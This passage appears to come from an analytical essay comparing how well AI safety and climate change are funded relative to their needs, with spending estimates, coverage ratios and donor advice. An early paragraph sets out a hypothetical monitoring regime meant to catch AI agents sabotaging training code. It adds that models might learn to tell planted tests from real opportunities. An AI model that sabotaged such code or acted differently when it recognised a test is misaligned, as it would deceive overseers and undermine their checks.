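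The estimate would also have to specify which work counts as safety and whether the total includes spending companies would have made anyway. It should list people, computing power and time separately from dollars, along with the agreements between companies or governments it relies on. Benefits lost through delay would need a separate figure. The total should be a range with probabilities, revised when new models or research results change the odds.

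Suppose a regulator wants five AI companies to monitor the AI agents that write their training code. The monitors must catch at least 99 percent of the sabotage attempts that testers plant. Each year, each company needs $100 million: $20 million for 40 staff at $500,000 each, including overheads, and $80 million for computing. The five companies therefore need $500 million a year. If they now spend $200 million a year, the coverage ratio is 40 percent.

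This ratio has a definite meaning for the regulator, unlike the 34 percent in the earlier example. The companies can argue about whether they need 40 people or 60, and a government can see what the other $300 million would pay for. A donor would still need to know how much each addition to the system reduces the risk, because the first $20 million might catch most of the sabotage and the last $20 million very little. And if next year's models can distinguish the planted tests from real opportunities, the regulator will need a better test before anyone can estimate what passing it costs.

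## Climate change and AI safety measured on the same basis

Without a costed plan for AI safety, nobody can calculate its coverage ratio the way they can for climate change. But with a reasonable estimate of what the world spends on AI safety now, we can calculate how large its funding need would have to be for its coverage to be worse than that of climate change.

### What the world spends on AI safety

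The figure of about $100 million a year used in earlier comparisons is out of date. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a syndicated New York Times article from 2025, attributes it to Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who analysed grant databases for 2024. Donors now give several times as much, and grant databases don't record what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated in November, lists the main donors. Its entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. According to a July version of the bulletin, the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

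These totals are probably too high. Some money appears twice because large donors give to smaller grantmakers that are also on the list. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme includes biological threats and the effects of AI on young people. PierreChuzeville, who counts only AI safety in a strict sense, puts 2025 donations at $220 million. However, public databases miss some large grants. Coefficient's database doesn't include a $160 million grant that Coefficient announced in July 2026.

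Company spending is harder to estimate. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a rough compilation, puts it at $400–700 million in 2025 for all the leading AI labs. Anthropic estimated that safety work took 6 percent of its research computing during one week in July 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the company's bill for the first half of the year, nearly four times what it was a year earlier. That bill covers both research and serving customers. At the 6 percent share, safety computing would cost about $540 million a year if half the bill went to research, or about $270 million if a quarter did. Neither figure includes salaries.

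*Safety Spending at Scale* estimates government spending at $100–200 million in 2025 and university spending at another $50–100 million, some of which probably came from the same governments and donors.

| Source of money | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | $0.2–0.6 billion | $0.9–1.9 billion |
| AI companies | $0.4–0.7 billion | $0.6–2 billion |
| Governments and universities | $0.15–0.3 billion | $0.2–0.5 billion |
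| Total | $0.8–1.6 billion | $1.7–4.4 billion |

The 2026 column involves a lot of guesswork. The low figure for donors is based on the assumption that half of Manifund's total is double counting or money for other causes. The high figure for companies is based on the assumption that three other companies spend about as much on safety computing as Anthropic might. The remaining figures come from applying the growth rates in *Safety Spending at Scale* to its 2025 estimates. About $1 billion for 2025 and $3 billion for 2026 are reasonable round numbers.

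Estimates of AI safety spending range from $100 million to a few billion dollars, partly because they cover different years and partly because some count only grants. They also depend on how safety is defined. Using a broad definition to count spending but a narrower one to estimate the funding need makes AI safety look better funded than it is.

### Filling in the three kinds of need

The next table sets out what is known about each problem's annual funding need under the three meanings of the term.

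| Meaning of "funding need" | Climate change | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a target | $7.8 trillion for mitigation; $305 billion for adaptation in developing countries | No accepted target or cost |
| Warranted spending | $0.3–9.5 trillion, for a climate finance goal | Zero to nearly $5 trillion, for the United States |
| Usable funding | Unknown | $0.92 billion from donors in 2028 |

Only the middle row has a figure for both problems, and both ranges are too wide to be of much use. The climate range, from a fraction of 1 percent of world GDP to around 9 percent, is the Oxford estimate of an economically justifiable finance goal, which isn't quite the same as what the whole world should spend on cutting emissions. The AI range comes from Jones's model after correcting for ten years of costs. It runs from nothing at a 1 percent risk of extinction to 15.8 percent of US GDP at a 10 percent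 risk.

The climate range is wide partly because people disagree about how much damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does. Suppose a tonne does $100 of damage, and that cutting emissions gets steadily more expensive, from nothing for the first tonne to $100 for the last tonne of a 30 percent cut. The world should then cut 30 percent of its roughly 37 billion tonnes a year, or about 11 billion tonnes. At an average of $50 a tonne, the warranted spending is $0.55 trillion a year. If a tonne does $200 of damage instead, and costs keep rising at the same rate, the world should cut 60 percent, or about 22 billion tonnes. The average cost is then $100 a tonne, and the warranted spending is $2.2 trillion a year, four times as much.

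Even an exact figure of this kind wouldn't give a coverage ratio, because these totals are incremental costs, while the $1.9 trillion spent on mitigation in 2024 is mostly gross investment.

PierreChuzeville modelled usable funding, the amount of donated money that AI safety organisations could spend responsibly as they hire and train people. The estimate is $0.92 billion in 2028, rising to $14.86 billion in 2035. But donors may already be giving more than $0.92 billion this year, even on the low estimate above, which halves Manifund's total. If so, either much of that money is going to work that the model leaves out, the field is growing faster than the model projects, or donors are giving more than the field can use well.

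The table has no matching figure for climate change. In *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy*, Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh (2021) expected the field to eventually absorb a surge of donations well, but thought the surge had probably made the average unfunded opportunity less valuable than it had been a few years before.

### Why Jones's figure can't go beside the cost of 1.5°C

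Because the table has gaps, a reader might compare the best-known figure for each problem instead. DT Next calculates that the world's $100 million of AI safety spending is 0.03 percent of Jones's figure of 1 percent of US GDP, about $300 billion. Climate mitigation has 24 percent of the funding it needs. On these figures, AI safety would seem to be about 700 times worse funded relative to its need.

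Updating the spending figure narrows that difference. At $3 billion a year, AI safety spending is 1 percent of Jones's figure, and its coverage is 24 times worse than climate change's, rather than 700 times worse.

The larger mistake is comparing $300 billion, an estimate of warranted spending, with $7.8 trillion, the cost of meeting a target. The earlier lead pipe programme had funding equal to 5 percent of the cost of its target but 12.5 percent of warranted spending. Mixing the two measures could therefore make one of two identical programmes look two and a half times worse funded than the other.

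The comparison also sets a sum for one country against a sum for the whole world, and different inputs could easily reverse the result. In Jones's corrected model, optimal US spending on AI safety is zero at a 1 percent risk, which would make AI safety overfunded. A single set of inputs does not justify that conclusion, and the 0.03 percent figure also depends on a single set.

### The break-even calculation

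Climate mitigation needs $7.8 trillion a year and receives $1.9 trillion, so it needs 4.1 times what it gets. At $3 billion a year in spending, AI safety is less well funded relative to its need than climate mitigation if it needs more than about $12 billion a year.

The ratio of need to present spending depends on which climate figure is used. Abraham and colleagues estimate that climate funding needs for 2031 to 2035 are at least $6.2 trillion, which is 3.3 times present spending. International public finance for adaptation covers 9 to 10 percent of the need in developing countries, so by that measure AI safety would be less well funded relative to need only if it needed more than about ten times its present funding.

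| Compared with | Climate coverage | Break-even multiple | AI safety need at $1 billion of spending | AI safety need at $3 billion of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation, lower-bound need | 31% | 3.3 | $3.3 billion | $10 billion |
| Mitigation, average need | 24% | 4.1 | $4.1 billion | $12 billion |
| International public adaptation finance | 9–10% | About 10 | $10 billion | $30 billion |

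Judging whether AI safety costs more than $12 billion a year is easier than estimating the cost itself. Someone who can't say whether it is $50 billion or $500 billion can still be confident that it is above $12 billion.

The climate figures are the costs of meeting targets, so a fair comparison needs the cost of meeting a target for AI safety. $12 billion a year is small compared with the industry's spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending on computing and infrastructure at a rate of nearly $18 billion a year, and it is only one of several leading companies. Keeping the most advanced AI under control at all of them, with inspectors, secure data centres and research into unsolved problems, could easily cost more than $12 billion a year. It would cost less if existing methods need only modest improvement, which some researchers think is possible.

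The proposals to reserve a share of resources for safety also point to a larger need. Devoting a third of research computing to safety would be 5.5 times Anthropic's 6 percent, enough to pass the first two thresholds but not the third. AI Futures Project suggests reserving 25 percent of all computing at a later stage. If research takes half of Anthropic's computing, that would be about 8 times what the company's safety work uses now, which also passes only the first two thresholds. If research takes a quarter, it would be about 17 times, which passes all three. These shares are judgements about what companies ought to do, however. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes the company's own figures as a snapshot that would probably shift if companies agreed to slow down.

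AI safety probably passes the first two thresholds if the target is to keep very advanced AI under control. It is much less certain to pass the tenfold threshold. At present spending, it would have to need $30 billion a year, and there is little support for a figure that high beyond a general sense that the problem is hard.

Evidence about how much money projects could use gives smaller multiples. Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai, a new grant programme, gave $1 million to 33 projects out of 581 applications in its first round. Reviewers had endorsed 91 of the applications. If all 33 funded projects were among those 91, and the others wanted similar amounts, funding every endorsed project would have taken about 2.8 times as much money. In the British government's Alignment Project, funding the whole shortlist would have taken at most 2.5 times the budget.

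PierreChuzeville's $0.92 billion for 2028 is 4.2 times the 2025 baseline, just above the 4.1 threshold. But it is only 2.2 times the $0.41 billion that donors are projected to give in 2027 under the same model. Whether the figure passes the threshold therefore depends on which year's spending it is compared with.

Other evidence suggests that the field can use more money than its funders expect. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker backed mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, estimated that its 2026 main round would give out $14–28 million, then recommended $63 million. But a second large donor had joined, so the increase could reflect more available money or more good projects.

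These smaller multiples suggest that existing AI safety organisations couldn't quickly spend ten times what they get. They don't show that AI safety is better covered than climate change. Drawing that conclusion would repeat the mistake made with Jones's figure, because it would compare the funding that organisations can use with the cost of meeting a climate target.

#### How growth moves the threshold

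AI safety spending is growing much faster than climate finance. Manifund's totals more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, while climate finance grew by an estimated 2.5 percent in 2025. If AI safety needs $10 billion a year, it had 10 percent of that in 2025, below the 24 percent for climate mitigation, and has 30 percent in 2026, above it. A claim in 2025 that AI safety had the worse coverage would therefore have been out of date within a year.

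If the need had tripled as well, though, coverage would still be 10 percent.

### Which rankings hold

| Measure | More neglected problem | What would reverse the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute neglectedness | AI safety | Nothing in the range of current estimates |
| Funding gap in dollars | Climate change | An AI safety need above about $5.9 trillion a year |
| Coverage ratio | Probably AI safety, for the cost of a target | An AI safety need below about four times present spending |

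Total spending on climate change clearly exceeds total spending on AI safety. Mitigation receives over 400 times as much as AI safety on the highest 2026 estimate in the table above, and 19,000 times as much on McAleese's. Even international public finance for adaptation, at $28.2–31.7 billion, is several times larger than the highest AI safety estimate. But the difference has narrowed. On 80,000 Hours' former neglectedness scale, AI safety would have scored 6 at $100 million a year and would score about 3 at $3 billion.

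Climate change has by far the larger funding gap on any modest estimate of what AI safety needs. If AI safety needs $12 billion and gets $3 billion, its gap is $9 billion, against $5.9 trillion for climate mitigation. Under Jones's corrected model, AI safety could have the larger gap, since a 20 percent risk of extinction would warrant US spending of over $7 trillion a year. But that again compares warranted spending on AI safety with the cost of meeting a climate target. If both gaps are based on warranted spending, the ranges overlap so much that either problem could have the larger gap.

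Robertson's argument depends on the coverage ratio, which is the least settled of the measures. Climate advocates who say that climate change is further from the funding it requires would have to show that AI safety needs less than about four times what it gets, and supporters of AI safety would have to show that it needs more. Nobody has shown either, although it seems more likely that AI safety needs more.

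### What a donor can affect

Donors can't close a gap of $5.9 trillion a year, and they don't control most of the money that could. Abraham and colleagues report that private companies, banks and households investing in their own countries supply 60 percent of mitigation finance. They group philanthropy with institutional investors, export credit agencies and some smaller sources. The whole group provided $24 billion in 2024, about 1 percent of climate finance.

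Banks lend to solar farms when they expect to be repaid, and families buy electric cars when the price is low enough. Governments can change those decisions through carbon prices, building standards and subsidies. Donors can try to influence governments, which is why Ackva and colleagues favour funding policy advocacy. Public budgets are so much larger than charitable ones that a small influence on them can outweigh a large direct donation. However, Ackva and colleagues warn that a campaign achieves nothing if it helps a country reach a target it would have reached anyway.

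Ackva and colleagues also advised donors to look for overlooked parts of the field. In 2021, industry received about 2 percent of philanthropic climate spending, even though the amount had doubled in a year. The United States and Europe received about 45 percent of the total but would produce at most 15 percent of future emissions. Ackva and colleagues didn't conclude that donors should simply move the money elsewhere, because rich countries' policies can make clean technology cheaper for everyone. They thought the effects abroad could easily be ten times as large as those at home. A small share of the money is a reason to look at a region or an industry more closely, but donors still have to find out what their money would do there.

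Climate stabilization, as Segall and Margetts call it, is a good example of a small field inside a large one. It covers research and monitoring to prevent the collapse of ice sheets and ocean currents, and possible interventions such as reflecting a little sunlight back into space. They estimate that governance and advocacy in this area receive less than $15 million a year worldwide, and describe such interventions as "neglected solutions to a non–neglected problem". Another $1 million would increase that budget by about 7 percent, compared with 0.00005 percent for spending on mitigation.

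Segall and Margetts argue that a few million dollars spent soon could help avoid trillions of dollars of damage. That depends on whether the techniques work, whether advocacy leads governments to prepare for them, and whether governments would use them safely. Segall and Margetts disclose that they manage a nonprofit that does this work. Knowing that the budget is small doesn't answer any of these questions, and small donors may find it hard to contribute. One reader who already supported research in the area replied that it had been difficult to find organisations ready to accept public donations.

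Totals for AI safety can mislead donors in the same way. Perhaps half the money comes from AI companies, which choose what their own researchers work on. A company has good reason to fund research that makes its models more reliable, but little reason to fund a campaign for laws that would restrict it. Donors may therefore add the most by funding work that companies won't. Coefficient Giving has tried to protect its ability to fund such work. When it invests in for-profit AI companies, it gives its shares to a malaria charity by default, according to Manifund, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds.

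A donor with $1,000 might be choosing between a group that advises governments on ice sheets and a group that works on AI treaties. The $1.9 trillion spent on mitigation has little bearing on that choice, since almost none of it goes to groups like the first. The billions that AI companies may spend on safety computing also have little bearing, since they won't pay for treaty negotiations.
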